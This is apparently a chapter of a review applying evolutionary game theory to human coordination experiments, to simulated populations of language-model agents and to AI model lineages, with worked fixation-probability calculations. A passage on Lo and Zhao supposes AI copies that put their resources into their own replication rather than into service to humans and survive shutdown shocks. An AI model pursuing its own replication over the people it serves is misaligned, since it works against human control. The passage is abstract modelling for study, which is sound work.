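Most stochastic models predict the risk-dominant strategy in two-strategy games. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested this prediction with stag hunts, which are coordination games with an efficient strategy, stag, and a safer one, hare. The running example is a stag hunt in which A is stag and has a basin of attraction of 1 − x* = 0.75.

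In their main treatment, 70 students played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Seven of the games show the pattern:

| Basin of stag | Invasion barrier x* | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.38 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 0.53 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.57 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
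| 0.76 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

Risk dominance predicted the majority's choice well. In round 15, most players chose stag in seven of the eight games where it was risk-dominant and in none of the others. But it did not predict the size of the majority. In the game with a basin of 0.57, one session ended with more than 90 per cent stag and another with less than 20 per cent. The size of the basin was a better predictor, although it made little difference below one half.

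If players respond to what others have just done, stag should spread when its first-round share is above the barrier and decline when it is below. This happened in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, stag started above the barrier but still declined, so players were somewhat more cautious than the model predicts.

Context also affects how people play. When Dal Bó and colleagues had other participants play the game with a basin of 0.38 on its own, stag became more common with experience and reached high levels, although it was not risk-dominant. In some sessions of the eight earlier experiments in their data, which had 970 participants, everyone chose stag when hare was risk-dominant. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the differences, since a payment method designed to make people risk-neutral hardly changed the results.

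One of those earlier experiments, by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), isolated the effect of a stronger incentive to play the best response. It used three stag hunts in which stag always had a basin of 0.2. Each of 24 groups of eight people played one of these games for 75 rounds. In the table, a loss of 1 equals the difference between what players earn when everyone chooses stag and when everyone chooses hare. The first row also includes groups from a later experiment with the same normalised payoffs.

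| Loss from leaving all-stag alone | Loss from leaving all-hare alone | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

The three games have the same best responses, so a model with uniform mistakes predicts the same behavior in all three. But players moved to hare faster when a wrong choice lost them more, as one would expect if larger payoff differences act like a higher β. Another possible reason is that in the last game, the gain from getting everyone to choose stag is small compared with the losses along the way, so players had less reason to try.

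Experiments on networks give conflicting results. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2012), experienced participants reached the efficient equilibrium even though it was not risk-dominant. Inexperienced groups adjusted gradually, and the shape of the network did not affect their chances of reaching the efficient equilibrium. Participants' reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise pushes groups towards the risk-dominant equilibrium.

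Charness, Feri and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, studied 580 people, initially in networks of five. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Games on Networks*, participants who knew the whole network typically played the stochastically stable equilibrium, even though it was inefficient. The theory's prediction of all-Safe is thus a reasonable first guess for a game like High and Safe, but it may well be wrong for experienced players.

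### Why ten people may not be enough

The best-known evidence on group size comes from the minimum-effort game of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Each player chooses an effort level, and pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, so any effort above that level is wasted. Groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the worst equilibrium, while pairs often reached the best one.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If each player makes a high effort with probability 95 per cent, a player in a pair has a 95 per cent chance that the other does so, but in a group of 15 the chance that all 14 others do is only 49 per cent. Lim and Neary point out that all the standard models in which players make mistakes predict the bad outcome in large groups, so the experiment can't show which of them is correct.

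Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, compared groups of ten with groups of 78 to 90, using 1,246 participants in all. For 50 rounds, each player decided whether to withdraw a deposit from a bank or wait. Everyone earned most if all of them waited, but waiting paid less than withdrawing once too many others withdrew. Before each round, the players saw a random announcement that predicted many or few withdrawals. The groups ended up as follows:

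| Share of withdrawals at which both choices pay the same | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 waited, 5 withdrew, 2 followed the announcements | All 8 withdrew |
| 50% | All 6 waited | All 4 waited |

The long-run model of Kandori and colleagues predicts withdrawing in the riskier game and waiting in the safer one, whether the group has ten members or 80. Its predictions were correct for all 12 large groups but wrong for seven of the 12 small groups in the riskier game.

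Chance in the first paid round could explain some of this variety. In one version of the riskier game, 23 per cent of players in small groups and 31 per cent in large ones withdrew at first, close to the barrier of 30 per cent. If each player withdraws with probability 0.3, the share who withdraw typically varies by 14 percentage points in a group of ten and by 5 points in a group of 84, so small groups are more likely to start far above or below the barrier.

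But luck at the start cannot be the whole explanation. In the other version, about two thirds of players withdrew at first. At that rate, a group of ten would have three or fewer withdrawals less than 2 per cent of the time, yet three of the six small groups did not settle on withdrawing. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that players in large groups are less certain about what others will do and have less influence on them. One person who waits changes the share withdrawing by ten percentage points in a group of ten, but by about one point in a group of 84. Standard models of adjustment do not include players who try to lead the others, so results from small groups may be a poor guide to large ones.

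### How people imitate and explore

All these experiments compared behaviour with the best response. To test pairwise comparison, researchers need players who can see how well others are doing. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) measured how players on a grid change strategy, and found that spontaneous changes, which correspond to mutations, were more frequent than many models assume.

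*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed a prisoner's dilemma played by 400 people in 25 groups of 16. In each of 25 rounds, every player chose one action against four neighbours on a four-by-four grid, then saw the neighbours' actions and payoffs. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while players in the other ten moved to random positions after every round.

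The results partly support the Fermi function. Players were more likely to switch when the best-performing neighbour with the other strategy had a larger payoff advantage, and the fitted selection intensity did not differ significantly between fixed and changing neighbours. But these estimates are based on each player's best neighbour with the other strategy, whereas pairwise comparison uses a randomly chosen role model, so the estimates cannot simply replace β in the formulas for fixation probabilities.

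It is also hard to tell imitation from coincidence. Players' choices matched the last action of their most successful neighbour about 75 per cent of the time. But that neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected seemed to be imitating. When Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned the neighbours in the data, the match rate was only slightly lower.

Players also switched strategy when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, which left them nobody to copy the other strategy from. This exploration became less common over time but remained substantial. The way players responded to cooperating neighbours also fits no simple imitation rule. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while people who had just defected were less likely to cooperate.

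Fixed neighbours did not increase cooperation. In simulations with the update rules fitted to the data, the grid did not help cooperation either, even in much larger populations, because frequent exploration broke up clusters of cooperators. The rule that cooperation spreads when b/c > k assumes that strategies change only by imitation, so it is a poor guide to experiments like this one.

### Which assumptions survive

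Myopic best response remains a plausible description of behaviour in coordination games when people see little more than the last round. It becomes unreliable when they can recognise a pattern, signal to others or draw on a norm from outside the laboratory. Some evidence also supports payoff-dependent imitation, but it does not favour the Fermi function over other imitation rules of this kind.

The experiments contradict the assumption that mistakes are uniform and independent. People deviate more when they have less to lose, and often in the direction that would benefit them. The logit rule is a better starting point, provided the analyst also tries a version in which only the worse-off group deviates. The estimate of β = 1.5 is specific to the colour game, where β weights the payoff difference between a player's own two options and a unit of payoff was worth two Swiss francs in the rounds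 chosen for payment. An analyst studying another game needs a new estimate or a wide range of values.

The rare-mutation limit is also hard to justify for people in small groups. If people deviate in 5 per cent of decisions, a group of 20 produces one deviation per round on average, so new mutants appear long before the descendants of earlier ones have taken over or died out. It is then better to use the exact stationary distribution, or a simulation with the measured exploration rate.

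## Simulating populations of language-model agents

In laboratory games, researchers watch people choose strategies and then work out which update rule fits their choices. In most studies of language-model populations, the models supply the strategies, but the researchers impose a Moran process or an imitation rule that decides which ones spread. The results show what would happen if selection acted on the agents' payoffs, but not whether deployed agents, or the people who use them, actually copy successful strategies.

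### The protocol

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, introduced the protocol that later studies follow. They prompt a language model to describe strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain words, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. A model then turns each description into a short program. Each attitude has 25 programs, and an agent with that attitude plays one of them at random in each match. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the version with noise, every move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

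Twelve agents then go through a Moran process. The group starts with either four agents of each attitude, or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other two attitudes. At each step, every agent plays every other, and its fitness is its total payoff. The run ends when all 12 have the same attitude.

Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times per condition for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar ran it 500 times per condition for four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) did the same for models from four Chinese labs. All three studies used three prompts. The default prompt describes the game directly, the second also has the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguises the game as a situation such as trade talks.

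### Takeovers against starting shares

If the three attitudes were equally fit, each would take over in proportion to its starting share. Aggressive agents would win a third of the balanced runs and two thirds of the others. The published results vary widely between models and prompts:

| Starting group | Drift alone | 2025 models | Western models, 2026 | Chinese models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
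| Balanced | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Balanced, with noise | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Aggressive majority, with noise | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Without noise, selection works against aggressive agents in balanced groups. With the default prompt, they took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

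The highest figure for a Western model, 77 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only ten points above what drift would produce from the same start. With 500 runs the standard error is about two points, so this small advantage is real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a much larger effect in the other direction. With the default prompt and no noise, its aggressive agents took over in only 12 per cent of runs, although they started as two thirds of the group.

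In the two 2026 studies, noise raised the number of aggressive takeovers in balanced groups for all 24 combinations of model and prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes it harder to detect aggression, because opponents can no longer tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. Many of the cooperative strategies resemble tit-for-tat, which also does worse when there are accidental defections. In most cases, noise moved the result closer to the drift value without giving aggressive agents a clear advantage.

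All 500 runs draw on the same 25 programs per attitude, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the model wrote 25 new ones. The results may also depend on which model converts the strategies into code. In May each provider's model coded its own strategies, whereas in August GPT-5.4 Mini coded all of them. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the aggressive share with the default prompt changed by at most four percentage points and the order of the labs stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of coding model has little effect, but a new set of strategies would be a stronger test of whether the labs differ.

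### Near-ties between cooperative and neutral agents

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, balanced groups without noise ended all-aggressive in 2 per cent of runs, all-cooperative in 49 per cent and all-neutral in 49 per cent. Cooperative and neutral agents cooperated with each other more than 99 per cent of the time, so their payoffs were almost equal. Once the aggressive agents are gone, which of these two types takes over therefore depends only on drift. Each type started with four agents, so each should take over in about half of the runs that don't end all-aggressive.

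Both 2026 studies nevertheless count "cooperative pluralities", cases where all-cooperative is the most common outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not qualify because neutral agents won four more of the 500 runs than cooperative agents did, though chance alone typically produces a gap of about 22 runs.

These counts are unstable. The Western count was originally 9 of 12 and rose to 10 when Zúñiga Bolívar replaced incomplete sets of strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Chinese count rose from 6 of 12 to 9 after the partial recoding. Every change was a swap between cooperative and neutral. The August paper also compares its count of 6 with the superseded Western count of 9.

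Sampling error is an unlikely explanation only for leads of about nine percentage points or more. Cooperative agents lead neutral ones by that much in three of the 12 Western cases and two of the 12 Chinese ones, and neutral agents never lead cooperative ones by that much. Drift cannot explain the largest lead, which is 70 per cent cooperative to 26 per cent neutral for GPT-5.4 Mini after self-criticism. In most other cases, the informative number is how often aggressive agents take over.

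### Checking one case exactly

Since the studies publish average payoffs, the exact fixation formula can check the simulations. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the default prompt and no noise, the payoffs per round are:

| | against cooperative | against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent earns | 3.000 | 1.074 |
| Aggressive agent earns | 1.079 | 1.017 |

Cooperative agents score higher against both types. Defection scores higher in any single round, but cooperation can score higher overall because the programs respond to what their opponents do.

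Now put one cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones. It earns 1.074, while the aggressive agents average 1.023, so γ(1) = 1.023/1.074 = 0.952. With six of each, the payoffs are 1.95 and 1.05, and γ(6) = 0.539. With 11 cooperative agents, γ(11) = 0.382. Adding up the products of all 11 ratios gives a denominator of 4.114, so

ρ = 1/4.114 = 0.243.

A neutral agent would take over with probability 1/12, or 0.083. The cooperative agent is about three times as likely to take over, but it still fails 75 per cent of the time because its initial advantage is only 5 per cent. A lone aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones takes over with probability 0.0004.

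The formula also reproduces the results for the simulated groups if we treat neutral agents as cooperative. It predicts aggressive takeovers in 1 per cent of balanced runs and 20 per cent of runs with an aggressive majority, compared with published figures of 2 and 22 per cent. For groups this small, we can therefore learn nearly as much from the average payoffs as from the 500 runs.

With the default prompt, the older ChatGPT-4o produced a coordination game instead, with an invasion barrier of 22 per cent. Against aggressive agents, aggressive agents earned 1.81 and cooperative agents 1.55. Against cooperative agents, cooperative agents earned 3.00 and aggressive agents 2.09. A lone cooperative agent has a fixation probability of 0.086, almost exactly the neutral value.

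The protocol sets fitness equal to payoff, so adding a constant to every payoff changes these results, as it does in the running game. If every GPT-5.4 Mini agent received ten extra points per round, a lone cooperative agent's fixation probability would fall from 0.243 to 0.108, and the rate at which aggressive agents take over balanced groups would rise from 1 to 23 per cent. The takeover rates are therefore more useful for comparing models under one fixed rule than for forecasting what a real population of agents would do.

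### Larger populations

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, varied the strength of selection directly by multiplying the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. For comparison, they computed the long-run shares of four standard strategies in a population of 100 under pairwise comparison with rare mutation and β = 0.1.

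Larger payoffs act like a higher β, so population size times selection intensity in that calculation ranges from 0.1, where drift dominates, to 10,000. Always-defect becomes more common as the payoffs grow, until it makes up nearly the whole population. In all 80 parameter combinations that Han and colleagues tried, it was more common at the largest payoffs than at the smallest.

The models' pooled play moved in the opposite direction. At payoff factors of 0.25 and above, 26 to 31 per cent of their records most resembled always-defect, compared with 45 to 100 per cent in the calculation. The pooled trend came mainly from the GPT and Grok models, and the others behaved differently. There was also no selection among the language models. Each kept its own way of playing and only the numbers in its prompt changed, so the mismatch does not refute the evolutionary model. The study does show that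 cooperation can depend on the units of payoff. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent across payoff scales, so a payoff table measured at one scale may not describe the same model at another.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reach a much less favourable result for cooperation. They simulate 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three models and told to be either collective or selfish. The assistants play games in groups of four or 64. Users then imitate each other by pairwise comparison, so a takeover here means that users have switched to another model lineage or instruction. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were:

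| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best.

In a May study, Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the selection mechanism might explain why cooperation survives among 12 agents but not here. Population size cannot explain the difference within this table, because it is 512 throughout while the size of the group that plays together varies. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more in their make-up,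 so some consist entirely of collective assistants and do very well, which gives other users a reason to imitate them.

The games also differ from the earlier protocol. An agent that stops cooperating in a two-player match punishes only the defector, whereas in these anonymous groups it punishes everyone. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the 12-agent studies give little reason to expect that large groups sharing a resource will cooperate.

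Drift matters less among 512 users than among 12 agents, and new variants appear much more often. In every generation, each user's model has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random, and so does their instruction, which amounts to two or three changes across the population. That is too frequent for the rare-mutation method, so simulating the whole process was the right choice. The broad conclusion was the same under weaker selection (β = 0.25) and stronger selection (β = 4). However, the simulation assumes that users imitate one another, and Willis and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

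### Do agents copy success?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models respond to incentives and to one another. In the game, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk level above zero. Four models also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. Several models correctly answered which choice paid more at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed. When their partners followed fixed rules, the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the equal share happened to be optimal.

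The models reacted to other players but did not copy them. Most contributed less when their group included more copies of Grok 4.20, the most generous contributor. Qwen3-235B gave more when its partners gave nothing. Han and colleagues found that, for all five of their models, a model's move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. These results are evidence against best response as an update rule for such agents, and they do not support simple imitation of other players' moves either.

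Neither study directly tests whether agents copy success. Huynh and colleagues imposed the copying themselves, applying pairwise comparison and rare mutation to the measured payoffs. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. All members share the same fate, so whoever contributes less ends up ahead, even if the group fails. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and it almost always contributed exactly the equal share. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight. The ranking changed under weak selection or when a competing model was removed, so it applies to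 these five models rather than to fair contributors in general.

Agents can also change without copying another agent's strategy. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates populations of rule-based agents, which copy the parameters of more successful agents, and populations of language-model agents, which read about observed outcomes, propose norms in words and vote on them. The winning norm goes into every language-model agent's next prompt, so a single vote can change the whole population at once, which a Moran process cannot represent.

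A simulated population can show a familiar overall pattern, but that pattern is not enough to identify the rule its individuals follow. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares a language model with people in repeated dilemmas on networks. The model reproduced the early decline in cooperation and its later stabilisation, but not how individuals behaved.

Agents might also take up a behaviour just because they have seen others do it. The behaviour could then spread even if it lowered their payoffs, so fixation probabilities based on payoffs would be misleading. Calculating better ones would require measuring how often agents adopt the behaviour after seeing it and how often they give it up after seeing others do without it. The ratio γ(j) depends on both rates.

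## Applying the methods to AI model lineages that run in many copies

Researchers choose a simulation's population size in advance, such as the 12 agents or 512 users in the previous section. The size is less obvious for AI systems in use. A developer may maintain several lineages (families of models related by descent), and one lineage can run as millions of separate copies. The fixation formulas give very different answers for five individuals and five million, so the analyst has to decide what N counts.

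### What to count

Drift comes from chance in what replaces what, so the natural unit is whatever people or events replace separately. That depends on the change under study:

| Change | Unit to count |
|---|---|
| A developer fails, and all its models disappear | Developers |
| A developer retires one model family and expands another | Lineages |
| A business swaps the model behind its product | Deployed models |
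| Agents restart with different instructions or memories | Copies |
| A new model learns from an older model's output | Training examples |

In each row, only units with independent fates count in full.

Published models use different units of evolution. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism. It reproduces when developers fine-tune it, train another model on its output or build its successor. Changes in architecture, data or training methods count as mutations. Training within a single run counts as development, like an animal's growth, rather than evolution.

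This population follows the Wright–Fisher process under certain assumptions, one of which is that a model's fitness does not depend on which other models are common. That rules out games like the running example. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. In one such laboratory population, models inherited a setting for how much of the code in their training data kept its brackets. Selection for the ability to tell valid code from scrambled code raised the average setting from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations.

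*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a much smaller unit. It defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several individuals, so population size measures computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

### Copies that fail together

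The infinite-population model may work poorly even with so many individuals, because copies in a lineage share weights, data and infrastructure. Lo and Zhao therefore separate luck that affects copies one at a time, which averages out within a lineage, from events that can hit all copies in the same generation, such as a failure of shared hardware, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Adding copies does not average out the effects of these shared events.

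In one example, each copy either spends a tenth of its resources on a service to humans or puts everything into replication. In a normal generation, a copy that helps averages 1.8 successors, and one that does not averages 2. In one generation out of 20, a shock strikes every copy, and humans restore only those that helped.

A lineage that never helps has the most successors per copy on average, 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If half of a lineage's copies help, the average is 1.83. But the first shock eliminates the lineage that never helps, whether it has a hundred copies or a billion. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the average logarithm of the growth factor determines long-run success. For the half-and-half lineage this is

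0.05 × ln(0.5) + 0.95 × ln(1.9) = 0.575,

compared with 0.558 if all copies help and minus infinity if none do. A model that compared average payoffs would pick the wrong winner.

The advantage of mixing depends on copies acting separately. If all copies of a lineage act alike in each generation, Lo and Zhao show that selection favours either always helping or never helping, unless the two are tied. The long run may also be too distant to matter. In three simulated cases, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to their long-run mixture, which is 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

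### Two illustrations

The next two calculations are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates for existing systems.

For the first, suppose a behaviour makes a lineage 10 per cent less fit at every frequency. Five equally large lineages compete, and at each step a descendant of one lineage replaces a whole lineage. This is a Moran process with N = 5 and r = 0.9, so the behaviour takes over from a single lineage with probability

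ρ = (1 − 1/0.9)/(1 − 1/0.9⁵) = 0.16.

A neutral behaviour would have a fixation probability of 0.2. If a million copies replaced one another independently instead, the fixation probability of a disfavoured behaviour that started in a single copy would have more than 45,000 zeros after the decimal point, so in practice it would never fix.

The second illustration covers cases between these extremes. Suppose there are L lineages of m copies each, and let κ be the correlation between the fates of two copies in the same lineage. This correlation is 0 if copies succeed and fail independently and 1 if they always share a fate. The calculation uses the design effect, a standard correction for clustered data, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for repeated answers from a language model.

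If each copy's outcome has variance V, the sum over m copies has m variances of V and m(m − 1) covariances of κV. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

V[1 + (m − 1)κ]/m.

An average over m/(1 + (m − 1)κ) independent copies would vary just as much. If the lineages are independent of one another, they count together as

Lm/(1 + (m − 1)κ)

independent units. For five lineages of a million copies:

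| Correlation κ within a lineage | Independent units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.001 | about 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 |

When m is large, the result is close to L/κ, and adding more copies barely changes it. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same limit to panels of language models that grade answers.

Suppose the worse behaviour from the first illustration fills one of the five lineages and κ is 0.1, so that it starts with 10 of 50 units. The Moran formula approximates its probability of taking over as (1 − 1/0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 1/0.9⁵⁰), or about 1 per cent, so a modest amount of independence among copies removes most of the risk.

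The formula applies only when whole lineages differ in the behaviour. Suppose half the copies in every lineage have a certain instruction in their prompt. A shock to one lineage then affects equal numbers of copies with and without the instruction, so the instruction's frequency does not change. That frequency drifts only through chance events that affect copies independently, so the relevant population can be in the millions even if κ is high.

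### When models learn from other models

When a new model trains on an older one's output, the number of copies of the older model doesn't affect drift. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in its output. The next model is trained on n examples of that output and reproduces the frequencies in them. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, with training examples as the individuals, so diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. If each new model learns from only 200 outputs, the lineage drifts like a population of 200, even if the older model ran in a million copies.

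Adding m examples of real data in each generation stops the decline. Let H be the probability that two random items from the model differ, and H* the same probability for real data. There are (n + m)² ordered ways to pick two training examples if the same example can come up twice. In n(n − 1) of them, both are different examples of model output, which differ with probability H. In m(2n + m − 1) of them, the two examples are distinct and at least one is real, and in the long run these differ with probability H* on average. Balancing the two sides gives

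(n + m)² H = n(n − 1) H + m(2n + m − 1) H*,

and therefore

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²).

When real examples are a small minority, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. One real example per generation therefore preserves two thirds of the diversity of real data, and ten preserve about 95 per cent, however much model output accompanies them. Preserving rare knowledge takes far more real examples, because an item that makes up one in 10,000 of them has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000.

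Gilestro also measured how far trained networks depart from this model. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost diversity more slowly than expected from drift. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Without real data, it went from thirty kinds of output to one within 15 generations, but with about 10 per cent real data it kept all thirty. The Wright–Fisher formula is therefore a good baseline, but a forecast for a particular network needs a correction based on measurements.

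Several models together can preserve more than a single model can. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of training data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models and retrained them on their pooled output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first, but the best number of models rose with the number of rounds.

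Their measure of diversity also accounts for unequal shares. If model i has share w_i, the effective number of models is exp(−Σ w_i ln w_i). Five lineages with equal shares count as five, but if one has 80 per cent of the use and the others 5 per cent each, they count as only 2.2.

### Are different models independent?

The second illustration assumed that lineages are independent, but tests of their errors suggest that they often are not. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random errors. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

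Researchers who use several models as a panel often convert such correlations into an effective number, using the formula from the second illustration. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

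Results are similar for other tasks. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested models for use in scientific work, *SynthAVE* (2026) used them to check product data, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used them to classify software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and the last figure in the table is calculated from the average correlation it reported.

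| Source | Models or configurations | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Wavering Oracles* | 7 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Counting developers or model families would therefore overstate diversity on these tasks. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84 per cent against 91 per cent).

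An effective number also depends on what it is meant to measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as about two votes when each answer was either right or wrong. The same models counted as 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured on how well they reproduced the spread of human opinions, and as 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured on how varied their deviations from that spread were.

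Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which is that models may agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard for everyone. Allowing for question difficulty removed most of the excess correlation on one leaderboard and made some correlations slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent.

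The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI models, the models seemed uncorrelated, because the statistical model attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. On a leaderboard with more varied models, some similarity remained, and it followed the models' origins rather than the kinds of question. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) adds that measures of diversity can partly reflect accuracy, since accurate models agree more often.

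This objection weakens the evidence but does not remove it. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, so the models' shared mistakes could not be mistaken for difficulty. At least two thirds of the panel's shortfall in accuracy remained unexplained. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models, shared failure still exceeded this baseline, but only by about 9 to 17 per cent of the largest possible excess. The finding that models fail together more than difficulty explains seems more secure than any particular estimate of the effective number.

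These correlations can't replace κ in the second illustration. They describe answers to test questions, whereas κ describes survival and replacement. They also compare different lineages, and correlation between lineages reduces drift, while κ increases it. If the growth of each of two lineages has variance V and their correlation is c, the difference in their growth has variance 2V(1 − c). This falls as c rises because an event that hurts both lineages equally leaves their relative shares unchanged.

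Correlated errors matter because lineages that respond alike carry the same variant. If all five lineages make the same mistake, that mistake has reached fixation, and customers cannot avoid it by switching developers.

### The case against small-population reasoning

Developers choose the next lineage by testing and comparing candidates rather than at random, and they redesign the losers. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares natural selection with inherited learning and with a process in which AI agents also search by generating and testing variants of themselves. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Effective learning removes this delay, and search speeds adaptation further. But if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, more search only brings the population to that behaviour sooner. The main risk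 is then systematic error, which a fixation probability based on drift does not measure.

This argument is strong for traits that developers measure but much weaker for traits that nobody tests, because untested traits spread or disappear with the lineage that happens to carry them, as a neutral mutation does when it lies next to a beneficial one. If an untested trait is unrelated to what developers select for and starts in one of five equally placed lineages, it still has a one in five chance of taking over, however carefully developers choose.

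Large performance gaps also reduce the role of chance. In a Moran process with five lineages, a variant that starts in one lineage takes over all five with probability 0.196 if it is 1 per cent less fit, 0.16 if it is 10 per cent less fit and 0.03 if it is half as fit. If buyers always choose the better of two products, the worse one can't spread. Small-population reasoning is therefore most useful for close competitors and for traits with little effect on sales.

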